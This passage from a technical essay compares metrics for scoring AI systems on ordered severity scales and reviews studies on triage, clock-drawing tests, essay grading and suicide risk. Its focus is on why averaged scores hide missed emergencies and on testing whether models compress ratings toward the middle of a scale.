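where bₖ is the boundary error rate, the share of all cases that the system puts on the wrong side of boundary k. Pedregosa and colleagues derive the same identity and use it to build training methods for ordered levels. They also show that an exact error can be expressed through boundaries, but only through the ones next to the true level, which is why exact accuracy does not change when a miss gets larger.

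Mean absolute error gives every boundary equal weight. A one-percentage-point drop in errors between home care and a routine appointment cancels a one-point rise at the emergency boundary, regardless of how much each kind of error harms patients. The section on weighting errors by their consequences covers unequal weights.

Pedregosa and colleagues also show that, to minimize expected absolute error, a system should place a case above a boundary only if the probability that it belongs there is more than half. If a patient has a 40% chance of being an emergency, the best answer by this measure is therefore a level below emergency. Few doctors would accept that rule, but developers who select models by mean absolute error favor models that follow it.

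### Sensitivity and specificity at each boundary

A boundary error rate combines cases rated too low with cases rated too high, and it depends on how many cases lie on each side of the boundary. Evaluators can borrow Frank and Hall's method to separate the two kinds of error.

Frank and Hall train a standard classifier on the yes/no question at each boundary. Subtraction then gives the probability of each level, as Barbero-Gómez, Gutiérrez and colleagues explain in *An ordinal CNN approach for the assessment of neurological damage* (2021). For example, the probability of level 3 is the probability of being above level 2 minus the probability of being above level 3.

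An evaluator needs only the system's finished answers. For boundary k, all levels up to k become "below" and all higher levels become "above". That reduces the confusion matrix to a two-by-two table with two rates:

sensitivity at k = cases truly above k that the system puts above k / all cases truly above k

specificity at k = cases truly below k that the system puts below k / all cases truly below k

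| | Boundary 1–2 | Boundary 2–3 | Boundary 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary error rate, X | 10.1% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Boundary error rate, Y | 9.3% | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| Sensitivity, X | 94.1% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Sensitivity, Y | 95.3% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Specificity, X | 80.0% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Specificity, Y | 80.0% | 95.3% | 97.1% |

The three error rates add up to 20.0% for each model, so both have a mean absolute error of 0.2. Y is slightly better at the two lower boundaries and worse at the top one, but these differences cancel in the sum.

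Even the error rate at the top boundary gives little sign of Y's failure, at 3.0% for X and 4.6% for Y. A model that never answered "level 4" would have an error rate of only 2.0% and would appear better than both. Gilbert's objection to Finley's tornado forecasts also applies at a single boundary. Sensitivity shows the failure clearly, at 90% for X and 10% for Y.

At the top boundary, sensitivity is the same as recall on the top level. At lower boundaries, sensitivity pools all the levels above the boundary, so it differs from recall on any single level. If Y assigns an emergency to level 3, the case still counts as a success at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. That is reasonable if the question is whether the patient sees a doctor within two days.

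Specificity has to be reported alongside sensitivity, because a system that labels every case an emergency has perfect sensitivity. At the top boundary, X and Y each raise 28 false alarms among the 980 cases below it, so X's higher sensitivity does not come from labeling more of the milder cases "level 4".

### Giving each level the same weight

Macro averages deal with rare levels in another way. The evaluator calculates a score separately for each level and then takes the plain average over the K levels:

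macro recall = (1/K) Σₖ recallₖ

macro-averaged mean absolute error = (1/K) Σₖ (mean absolute error on the cases truly at level k)

Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani proposed the macro-averaged error in *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression* (2009). They were concerned that most data sets with ordered levels are highly imbalanced, so ordinary measures make a trivial system that puts every item in one class look better than it is. Their measure has since become common. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019) describes a tweet-rating contest that used it as the main measure for a five-point scale, and *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game* (2026) uses it because game designers create far more low-level monsters than high-level ones.

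Macro recall is 82.4% for X and 63.4% for Y. When all errors are one level, the macro-averaged error is 1 minus macro recall, or 0.176 for X and 0.366 for Y. When some errors are larger, the macro-averaged error is higher than that, because macro recall counts every miss equally regardless of size. If every level has the same number of cases, macro recall equals exact accuracy and the macro-averaged error equals the error averaged over all cases.

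Both measures distinguish the models because one case at level 4 now has 20 times the weight of one case at level 2. But a macro average can still hide complete failure at one level. On a four-level scale, a system that misses every top-level case but gets all the others right still has a macro recall of 75%.

Weighting every level equally is also arbitrary. ChatGPT Health's macro recall on the clear cases was 63.4%. Getting every home-care case right would have raised it by 16 points, while catching every emergency would have raised it by 13, so a developer who followed macro recall would work on home-care cases first.

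Barbero-Gómez and colleagues, who graded brain scans of patients with suspected Parkinson's disease, also report the lowest recall at any level, which good results at other levels cannot offset. More than 60% of their scans were of healthy people, and they wanted to be sure that a model did not improve by ignoring some classes. The lowest recall is 79.5% for X and 10.0% for Y, the largest gap of any single-number summary here.

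Its drawback is that the weakest level may not be the most important one. In the ChatGPT Health test, the lowest recall was 35.2%, on home-care cases, so recall on emergencies could have fallen from 48% to 36% without changing the summary. The figure is also unstable when a level has few cases. With 20 cases at level 4, one patient changes that level's recall by five points (the section on collecting severe cases covers confidence intervals).

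Macro recall and the lowest recall have the advantage that, like the per-level recalls they are computed from, they do not shift with the case mix. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that scores pooled over all cases generally do, and mean absolute error is a pooled score.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between a system and the reference labels with the disagreement that chance would produce. In the quadratic version, each miss counts by the square of its distance, so a two-level miss counts four times as much as a one-level miss and a three-level miss nine times:

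κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of cases with reference level i that the system puts at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the system assigned the same answers to cases at random. It equals the total for row i times the total for column j, divided by N. A perfect system scores 1, and one that performs at chance scores 0.

The upper sum is 200 for both X and Y, since each makes 200 one-level errors. The lower sum is 1,389 for X and 1,326 for Y, so kappa is 0.856 for X and 0.849 for Y. This small difference comes only from the spread of the models' answers. X answers "level 4" more often, which increases the disagreement expected by chance and so raises its kappa.

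This can rank the worse model higher. Suppose all 56 of Y's errors on level 3 were predictions of level 4, instead of half of them. Y would then make 58 level-4 predictions, two of them correct. Its accuracy and mean absolute error would not change, but its kappa would rise to 0.861 and exceed X's.

Papers also use different weights. Barbero-Gómez and colleagues use the plain distance between levels instead of its square, which would give X a kappa of 0.778 and Y 0.773. A reader who compares a linear kappa from one paper with a quadratic kappa from another may mistake a difference in formula for a difference in quality.

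Triage studies often report the quadratic version. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Physicians had triaged each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale where level 1 is the most urgent. A negative mean deviation in the table means that a model rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the physicians did.

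| Model | Exact agreement | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean deviation in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 59.4% | 0.467 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | −0.46 |
| Qwen | 36.7% | 0.304 | −0.67 |
| Grok | 34.2% | 0.261 | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | −0.15 |

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek agreed with the physicians on 16 more patients in every 100. Gemini made more errors, so its errors must have been smaller on average or its answers more spread out. Claude has higher exact agreement than Gemini but a lower kappa. The mean deviation is misleading because answers that are too urgent cancel answers that are not urgent enough, which is why it is closest to zero for GPT-5 Instant, the model with the lowest kappa.

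The paper's abstract and results section give conflicting figures for Claude. The abstract reports a kappa of about 0.467 for both Claude and DeepSeek, and a raw accuracy of 61.7%. The results section reports a kappa of 0.402 for Claude and no more than 59.4% exact agreement for any model. The results section is more likely to be right, because when Nedos and colleagues compared the models on identical sets of patients, Claude's kappa was 0.074 below DeepSeek's and 0.059 below Gemini's. Those gaps are consistent with a kappa of 0.402 for Claude and rule out a tie with DeepSeek.

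None of these columns shows how often a model missed the most urgent patients. The closest evidence comes from a separate task, in which the models chose a clinic for each patient. Claude was the most accurate, at 67.1%, but its F1 score for the shock room, which takes the most critical patients, was 0.185. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "shock room" answers that were right) and recall (the share of shock room patients the model identified), so at least one of the two was low.

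Verbal labels for kappa make the problem worse. Nedos and colleagues follow a common convention in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Model Y misses 18 of the 20 most serious cases, yet its agreement with the experts counts as "almost perfect" under this convention.

### The Closeness Evaluation Measure and three formal tests

Amigó and colleagues start from three properties that a metric for ordered levels should have.

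- **Ordinal invariance.** The score should not change if someone renumbers the levels while keeping their order, for instance from 1, 2, 3 to 11, 24, 39. Mean absolute error fails, because it depends on the gaps between the numbers.
- **Ordinal monotonicity.** Moving an answer closer to the true level should improve the score. If the true levels of three cases are 3, 4 and 5, the answers 2, 3 and 4 are better than 1, 2 and 3. Exact accuracy fails, because it is zero for both.
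- **Imbalance.** An error on a case from a small level should lower the score more than an error on a case from a large level. Exact accuracy and ordinary mean absolute error both fail.

The Closeness Evaluation Measure (CEM) is designed to have all three properties. It replaces the distance between two levels with the number of cases that lie between them. If a conference's reviewers rarely choose a clear "accept" or "reject", then "weak accept" and "weak reject" are nearly the ends of the scale, and confusing them is a serious error. If most reviewers do choose a clear "accept" or "reject", the same two ratings are close together.

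For a case that the system puts at level i and whose true level is j, the closeness is

prox(i, j) = −log₂((half the cases at level i + all cases from the next level up to and including j) / N)

where "next" means next in the direction of j. If i and j are the same, only half the cases at that level count. CEM is the sum of these values over all cases, divided by the sum for a perfect system.

In one of the paper's examples, two systems rate 100 texts as negative, neutral or positive, and each gets 70 right. The first confuses positive with negative 11 times and the second 6 times. Their exact accuracy is the same, but CEM gives them 0.71 and 0.76.

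The result is less helpful for X and Y, whose CEM scores are 0.884 and 0.869. Rare levels have more weight, since a correct answer adds 6.64 to the sum at level 4 and 2.32 at level 2, but the logarithm keeps the difference small. Putting a level-4 case one level too low reduces the sum by 4.00, less than three times the reduction for a one-level error at level 2, even though level 2 has 20 times as many cases. CEM also treats levels 3 and 4 as close together because so few cases lie between them. These weights and distances depend on how many test cases are at each level, which has no bearing on how much harm a missed emergency does.

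The table below compares the scores on the three properties. The judgments come from Amigó and colleagues, except those for the lowest recall, which follow from its definition.

| Metric | X | Y | Invariance | Monotonicity | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% | yes | no | no |
| Within-one accuracy | 100% | 100% | yes | no | no |
| Mean absolute error | 0.200 | 0.200 | no | yes | no |
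| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.856 | 0.849 | no | can be | can be |
| CEM | 0.884 | 0.869 | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro recall | 82.4% | 63.4% | yes | no | yes |
| Macro-averaged absolute error | 0.176 | 0.366 | no | yes | yes |
| Lowest recall | 79.5% | 10.0% | yes | no | yes |

The only metric with all three properties hardly separates the two models, while three metrics that each lack one property separate them clearly. The properties concern the order of the levels and how common they are, but none of them takes harm into account.

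Amigó and colleagues also tested the metrics on system outputs from six text-classification data sets. They measured how well a gain on each metric tracked simultaneous gains in accuracy, in the ordering of cases, and in how much a system's answers reveal about the true classes. CEM came first on four data sets and within 0.01 of first on the other two. Within-one accuracy did badly, with a correlation of −0.19 on one data set, as expected on scales with only three classes. The experiment supports CEM as a general-purpose measure, such as for ranking entries in a sentiment-analysis contest, but does not test whether CEM picks the safer of two triage systems.

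The same experiments count somewhat against macro-averaged error. System rankings by CEM and by exact accuracy were the most stable across parts of the data, with a correlation of 0.57. Rankings by macro-averaged error and within-one accuracy were the least stable, at 0.49. A measure that weights rare and common levels equally will tend to change sharply when a few cases change.

For a severity scale, the best choice is usually sensitivity and specificity at the boundary where a miss does the most harm. Better results on milder cases far from that boundary cannot raise either one. Macro-averaged error is a reasonable addition for comparing systems over the whole scale, because it accounts for the size of errors and gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Kappa is useful mainly for comparison with earlier studies that used the same scale and a similar mix of cases.

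### Ranking patients instead of placing them

Some studies test whether a system can put cases in the right order, rather than asking it to assign levels. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the notes on two children at a time and asked which child was more seriously ill. The 114,052 pairs came from two children's hospitals in California, and the children in each pair had different levels on the Emergency Severity Index. The model was right in 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

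| Difference between the two children | Accuracy, depending on the levels |
|---|---|
| One level | 61–78% |
| Two levels | 81–88% |
| Three levels | 92–94% |
| Four levels | 96% |

Accuracy was lowest, at 61%, when the choice was between the two most urgent levels, "immediate" and "emergent". This barely affected overall accuracy because about half of all pairs combined the two most common levels, "urgent" and "less urgent". Without those pairs, overall accuracy was 78%, and without any pairs one level apart, it was 87%. The same model could have scored any of these figures on a benchmark that drew its pairs differently.

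Within-one accuracy is a lenient measure because it counts every confusion between neighbouring levels as a success, and those levels are the hardest for systems to tell apart.

Correct ordering is not enough for triage. Amigó and colleagues give the example of a system that rates three items very high, high and low when their true levels are high, low and very low. The system orders the items perfectly but gets every level wrong. Narang and colleagues have in mind a nurse deciding whom to see next in a full waiting room. A ranking can help with that, but it cannot show whether a chatbot would tell a parent at home to go to hospital.

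### Systems that tie on every average

Using several averaged metrics does not necessarily help tell systems apart. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) compared 11 systems for grading cyberbullying in 9,553 Instagram comments, mostly as mild, moderate or severe. Only 5.1% of the comments were severe. The five strongest systems had macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the levels) between 0.68 and 0.70. The competitive systems also had similar scores on quadratic weighted kappa, at about 0.50 to 0.55, and on mean absolute error, at about 0.31.

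To choose the base language model for these systems, the team had first compared several candidates on a four-level scale that included "not cyberbullying". All of them had within-one accuracy between 96.7% and 97.2% and kappa between 0.70 and 0.73. Kappa was much higher than in the main comparison, although macro-F1 was slightly lower. The extra level probably explains much of the higher kappa, because a wider range of levels increases the disagreement expected by chance. This raises kappa even if a system is no better at telling moderate comments from severe ones.

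Systems with similar scores did not behave alike. Bisharat and colleagues compared two versions of one system, with macro-F1 scores of 0.682 and 0.693, and found that they gave different levels to 19% of the comments. One version rated 4.4% of comments severe and the other 3.5%, so a platform that sent every severe comment to a human moderator would send about 420 or 335 comments, depending on the version. Similar scores could still mean that the systems are similarly good. The labels also limit what any metric can detect here, since all five annotators chose the same severity for only 4.1% of comments.

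## Testing whether a model avoids the extreme levels

A system may do badly on the most serious level because it compresses its ratings toward the middle of the scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected this problem, also called central tendency bias, in ChatGPT Health. Low recall at the ends of the scale does not prove compression, because a generally inaccurate system will also miss cases there.

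### The test procedure

The test set should have about the same number of cases at each level, or the evaluator can give each level the same total weight. Otherwise, a model that avoids the top level can appear to overuse it. Model Y from the previous section finds only 2 of the 20 level-4 cases, but it also puts 28 level-3 cases at level 4. It therefore answers "level 4" 30 times, more often than the 20 cases that belong there. With equal weights, only 5% of its answers are "level 4", although 25% of the cases belong there.

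The evaluator then averages the predicted levels separately for each true level, plots these averages against the true levels, and fits a straight line:

mean predicted level = a + b × true level

A perfect system has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A system that compresses the scale rates the lowest cases too high and the highest too low, so its slope is below 1. If it gave every case the same level, the slope would be 0. Being equally harsh at every level lowers the line but keeps the slope close to 1, so the slope helps distinguish compression from general harshness. Like mean absolute error, the calculation treats all steps between levels as equal.

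A slope below 1 can also come from ordinary errors, because errors at either end of the scale can only go toward the middle. Suppose a system on a six-level scale is off by one level in a fifth of cases at every level, and at the four middle levels its errors go up and down equally often. Its slope is 0.94. A system that never uses the two end levels but is otherwise always right has a slope of 0.71. The evaluator therefore needs a baseline, ideally a model trained on labelled cases from the same scale and tested on the same set.

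It is also useful to count errors toward the centre, which are cases in the lower half of the scale that the system rates too high and cases in the upper half that it rates too low. A less accurate system will make more of these errors whether or not it avoids the extremes, so it helps to report them as a share of all errors as well as of all cases. Finally, the evaluator compares how often the system uses each level with how often that level is the correct answer.

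| Each level weighted equally | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Errors toward the centre, share of all cases | 12.6% | 32.1% |
| Errors toward the centre, share of all errors | 71% | 88% |
| "Level 4" answers (25% of cases belong there) | 25% | 5% |

Unlike the slope, the plot shows which end of the scale the model gets wrong. Y's average prediction rises from 1.2 at level 1 to 3.0 at level 3, much as it should, but reaches only 3.1 at level 4.

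### The clock-drawing audit

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) ran these checks on the Clock Drawing Test, a bedside test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock), the most serious level, to 5 (accurate).

The drawings came from a US survey of people aged 65 and over. The team set aside about a fifth of the survey's 63,351 drawings for testing. Only 97 of those, less than 1%, had a score of 0. The team used all 97 and sampled 100 drawings at each of the other five levels, for a total of 597.

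Four language models that accept images scored each drawing from a written description of the six levels, without examples. The table compares them with a baseline, the best of several vision models that the team trained on other drawings from the same survey. Sensitivity and specificity refer to the boundary between 3 and 4, because the team counted scores of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment.

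| Model | Mean absolute error | Within-one accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 matches the trained model on within-one accuracy. But it gave the right score to only 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and 22% of those that deserved a 5. It raised 57 of the 97 zeros to 1 and lowered 60 of the 100 fives to 4, and these 117 errors all count as successes under within-one accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved one.

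The formal comparisons with the baseline are weaker than these figures suggest. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the vision model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096. As the true score rises from 0 to 5, GPT-5's average prediction therefore rises by about a quarter of a level less than the vision model's.

Errors toward the centre made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the vision model's, a statistically significant difference. However, GPT-5 also made more errors overall. The published error figures imply that it gave the wrong score to about 57% of the drawings, compared with about 42% for the vision model. Errors toward the centre made up roughly 60% of all errors for both models, so the gap between 34.0% and 25.6% mostly reflects GPT-5's lower accuracy.

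The counts at individual levels are better evidence, and they differ between the two ends of the scale. At the bottom, GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings whose true score was 0, but to only 2% of those whose true score was 1. It could tell the two groups apart, but it required a much worse drawing than the human scorers did to give a 0, as expected under compression.

At the top of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 true fives and to 26 of the 100 true fours. Its top scores did not separate the fives from the fours, so it may not have detected the difference that the human scorers saw at this end. Zhang and colleagues take the 26 as proof that the model can give the top score and is reluctant to do so when a drawing deserves it. But a model that was only reluctant would still give more fives to the better drawings.

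GPT-5's most common errors at the extremes, scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4, leave the drawing on the same side of the boundary between 3 and 4. They would not change anyone's screening result, though they would matter to a clinic that treated a 0 as more urgent than a 1. Gemini, however, gave a 3 or lower to 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, so it flagged most of the unimpaired people as impaired.

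### Changing the prompt

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the prompt was responsible. In one variant, they included 30 drawings with their correct scores, five for each level, in case GPT-5 had avoided the extremes for lack of examples. In another, they removed the medical language and told the model it was an expert in image quality, in case medical topics made it cautious.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Mean absolute error | Within-one accuracy | True 0s right | True 5s right |
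|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scale only | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Medical language removed | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled accuracy on the fives but helped little with the zeros, the most impaired group. Removing medical language greatly reduced accuracy on the fives and barely changed it on the zeros, which counts against the idea that medical caution causes the problem. However, some medical language remained, since the request still called the picture a "Clock Drawing Test image".

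Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression is intrinsic to current models and does not come from the prompt. Two variants are weak evidence for that, and a gain of 30 percentage points from adding examples suggests that the prompt matters a good deal, at least at the top of the scale. The results do show that most of the zeros still received too high a score after two obvious remedies.

The team also ran GPT-5 on 386 drawings from a clinical population in Thailand. GPT-5 again tended to score the low drawings too high and the high drawings too low. The team reports this as a pattern in the confusion matrix, without error rates or a comparison with a trained model, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size.

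### Essay grading

Language models also grade student essays, and a grader that compresses the scale scores the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each. The essays were for the national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Six of the models were versions of Claude, and the others came from Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family.

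The models' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. The models were also harsh overall, with the published figures averaging about 88 points below the human scores across all 12 models and all the essays. Relative to that average, the models scored the weakest essays about 150 points higher and the strongest about 128 points lower, so the compression was similar at both ends.

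Correlation with human scores, the usual measure of a grader's quality, did not reveal any of this. It fell between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model, although the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points.

Sunkavalli treats the figures of 62 and 216 as upper bounds because errors in the human scores can produce some of the same pattern, as the next section explains. A second collection, of 1,400 English essays, allowed a stricter check because two trained people had scored each essay independently. The check covered 11 models on four sets of 350 essays.

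The slope in the table shows how the gap between the models' scores and the human scores changes from weak essays to strong ones. A negative slope means compression. The harshness column averages the published figures for the 11 models. Both columns are percentages of each set's score range.

| Essay set | Average gap from human scores | Median slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | −31% | −27% | Compression in all 11 models |
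| Set 1 | −24% | −14% | Compression in all 11 models |
| Set 2 | −14% | not given | No compression |
| Set 8 | −8% | +8% | Reversed |

On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the models exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays. The same 11 models therefore compressed the scores on two sets but not on the other two, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to avoid extreme scores.

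The table also shows that compression was strongest where the models were harshest. Four sets are too few to establish a relationship, but I would expect one because a harsh grader can take many points off a strong essay but soon reaches the bottom of the scale with a weak one. General harshness can therefore lower the slope without any tendency toward middle scores. An evaluator should check whether many of the weakest cases have the lowest possible score.

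Sunkavalli preregistered the study's main hypotheses, but the analysis of compression was exploratory. Sunkavalli advises users to test for compression on their own essays rather than assume it is present or absent.

### Preferences for particular numbers

A model may also overuse a level because of the number attached to it. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) asked small Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to rate summaries of news articles on the same five-point scale, numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. A model that judged only the summaries would rank them the same way under every numbering.

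The rankings changed considerably. The rank correlation between Llama 3.1-8B and human raters on summary coherence was 0.43 when the scale was numbered 3 to 7 and 0.26 when it was numbered 2 to 6. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation was 0.47 with 1 to 5 and 0.31 with 2 to 6.

On the 2-to-6 version, the Llama models favored 4, the middle of the scale, while the smaller Qwen models favored 2, the bottom. The Qwen models also leaned toward 2 on the 0-to-4 version, where it is the middle, so an evaluator who used only that version could mistake a preference for the number 2 for compression. The comparison is slightly weakened because Fujinuma counted unreadable answers as the lowest score, which would add some 2s on the 2-to-6 version.

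An evaluator can rule out this explanation by repeating the test with different numbers, or with letters or words. Fujinuma tested only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may be less sensitive to the numbering.

### Triage studies with strong results on emergencies

In several triage studies, models did best on the most urgent level. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in April 2026 on cases from five public collections. The models chose among the same four recommendations as in the ChatGPT Health test, and 527 of the cases had a single correct level.

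Emergencies had the lowest error rates overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 260 of 262 (99.2%), and the worst model, the small Qwen 2.5 7B, missed about a third. Home-care cases were harder, with error rates from 13% for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 to 84% for Llama 3.3 70B. In most models, the errors on mild cases reflect a general tendency to recommend more care than necessary.

Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, did compress the scale. They gave most of the home-care, routine and emergency cases the same answer, a doctor within 24–48 hours, so they made almost no errors on the cases where that answer was right. Judged only by recall for that level, they would look like the best models in the study, but counting how often they used each level shows that they overused this one.

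Linzmayer and colleagues also let the models reply freely and used a language model to judge how urgent each reply was. When a model's free reply and its chosen letter disagreed, the reply was less urgent 91% of the time. With free replies, accuracy improved on the two milder levels and fell on the two more serious ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of cases rated too low rose from 7% to 26%. This is a downward shift along the whole scale rather than compression, because it moves emergencies toward the middle but home-care cases away from it. Testing only emergencies would not distinguish a downward shift from compression.

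*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between emergencies and milder cases. In August 2026, the researchers sent 50 cases written in Chinese, three times each, to six chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. The chatbots replied in free text, and two urologists sorted the replies into three levels.

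| Correct level | Cases | Recall, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department now | 25 | 93–100% |
| Routine outpatient visit | 14 | 79–88% |
| Home observation | 11 | 52–88% |

The chatbots kept 96–100% of the milder cases out of the emergency department, so they did not reach these results by sending everyone there. Almost all their errors on home-observation cases must therefore have been recommendations for an outpatient visit, which is the middle level. But they also sent some outpatient cases home, so the errors look more like difficulty with the boundary between home and outpatient care than a preference for the middle level. The home-observation figures come from only 11 cases, and many of the emergencies, such as testicular torsion, have well-known warning signs.

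Cai and colleagues cite earlier emergency department studies that show the same tendency. In one, GPT-4 was right for 71% of all patients and 85% of those at the two most urgent of five levels. But the study pooled those two levels, so the 85% figure may not show whether a model moves patients from the first level to the second. Narang and colleagues found these two levels the hardest to tell apart.

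*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared models with triage nurses using the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. Quadratic weighted kappa between the models and the nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that led the model through the triage rules step by step achieved the top result. Kappa alone doesn't show whether a model avoids the extreme levels, because a value of 0.18 could come from compression, a general shift or random errors. The prompting method appeared to matter more than the choice of model, which suggests that a compression test on one prompt may not predict results on another.

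### Ratings of suicide risk

Research on suicide risk seems to contradict the compression hypothesis most directly, because several studies found the weakness at the intermediate levels. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies and concluded that chatbots agreed adequately with experts at the extremes of risk but could not tell the intermediate levels apart.

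That conclusion depends heavily on a study by McBain and colleagues, who sent 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions that experts considered very low risk, and none of the three chatbots directly answered the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, how often the chatbots answered did not track the experts' ratings. But McBain and colleagues measured whether a chatbot answered a question, not how it would rate a person's risk.

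In another study in the review, Lauderdale and colleagues did ask for ratings. Three chatbots rated the most acute of the veterans' cases lower than mental health professionals did and the least acute higher, which is the pattern compression produces.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to apply part of the test. In the study, Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, assessed 100 conversations from a German crisis chat service for young people, 25 at each of four risk levels. The table shows its results when the prompt included examples. The third column of figures is approximate, calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

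| Risk level | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy | Share of the model's ratings | Agreement among human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0.71 | 19% | 0.91 |
| Moderate | 42% | 0.54 | 35% | 0.67 |
| High | 48% | 0.59 | 35% | 0.63 |
| Very high | 31% | 0.61 | 14% | 0.76 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is lowest at the moderate level, where Thomas and colleagues describe the model's performance as close to random. But sensitivity is lowest at the very high level, where the model missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The two measures are lowest at different levels because an intermediate level has neighbors on both sides, and cases wrongly placed in it from either side lower its specificity. Human raters also agreed less about the moderate and high levels than about the two extremes, so the reference labels are less reliable there.

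The model's ratings fell in the two end levels much less often than the correct 25%, so they were compressed toward the middle even though the moderate level looked weakest. The researchers calculated each rating by adding up the model's yes-or-no answers to 16 questions about risk factors, rather than asking it to choose a level. A person at very high risk has many of these factors, so most mistakes lower the total, while most mistakes about a person at low risk raise it. Errors on individual questions can therefore compress the ratings even if the model has no tendency to avoid the extremes.

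Without examples in the prompt, the same model rated about 60% of the conversations as low risk and fewer than 2% as very high risk. It correctly rated 93% of the low-risk conversations but only 6% of the very-high-risk ones. The main problem was a shift toward low risk, and the prompt alone caused the change from one pattern to the other.

Some studies report only that most errors are small. Patil and Tao (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, had six models rate Reddit posts on a seven-level scale and found that most models, when they erred, typically confused adjacent levels. That result is compatible with compression, a general shift, or errors in both directions.

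### How general the pattern is

Whether a model avoids the extreme levels depends on the task at least as much as on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to 3% of the clock drawings that deserved it, but it recognized 99% of the emergencies in AcuityBench. GPT-5-mini was right on 87% of the home-care cases in AcuityBench, while ChatGPT Health, which ran on the same model, was right on 35% of the home-care cases in a separate test. These comparisons involve different cases and prompts, but they show that a model that avoids the extreme levels on one task may not avoid them on another.

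The strongest current evidence for compression at both ends comes from the four language models in the clock-drawing audit and from the 11 essay graders on two of their four sets. In triage, the clearest examples are two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer commercial models usually recognize emergencies with well-known signs and err more often on patients who could stay at home or wait for an appointment. The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested on psychiatric cases show the same pattern.

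None of the studies with strong results on emergencies was designed to compare textbook cases with cases just above the emergency boundary, such as the worsening asthma that ChatGPT Health usually missed.

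## Finding the cause before correcting it

Compression has several possible causes, and a correction that suits one can do harm when the cause is another. Some apparent compression comes from the test itself, so an evaluator should rule that out before changing the model.

### Noise at the ends of the scale

A merely imprecise rater on a six-level scale might aim one level too high in 20% of cases, one level too low in another 20%, and get the rest right. It cannot rate top-level cases any higher, so it correctly rates the 20% it would otherwise have rated too high. The same happens with the too-low ratings at the bottom level. Its accuracy is therefore 80% at the top and bottom levels and 60% at the four levels in between.

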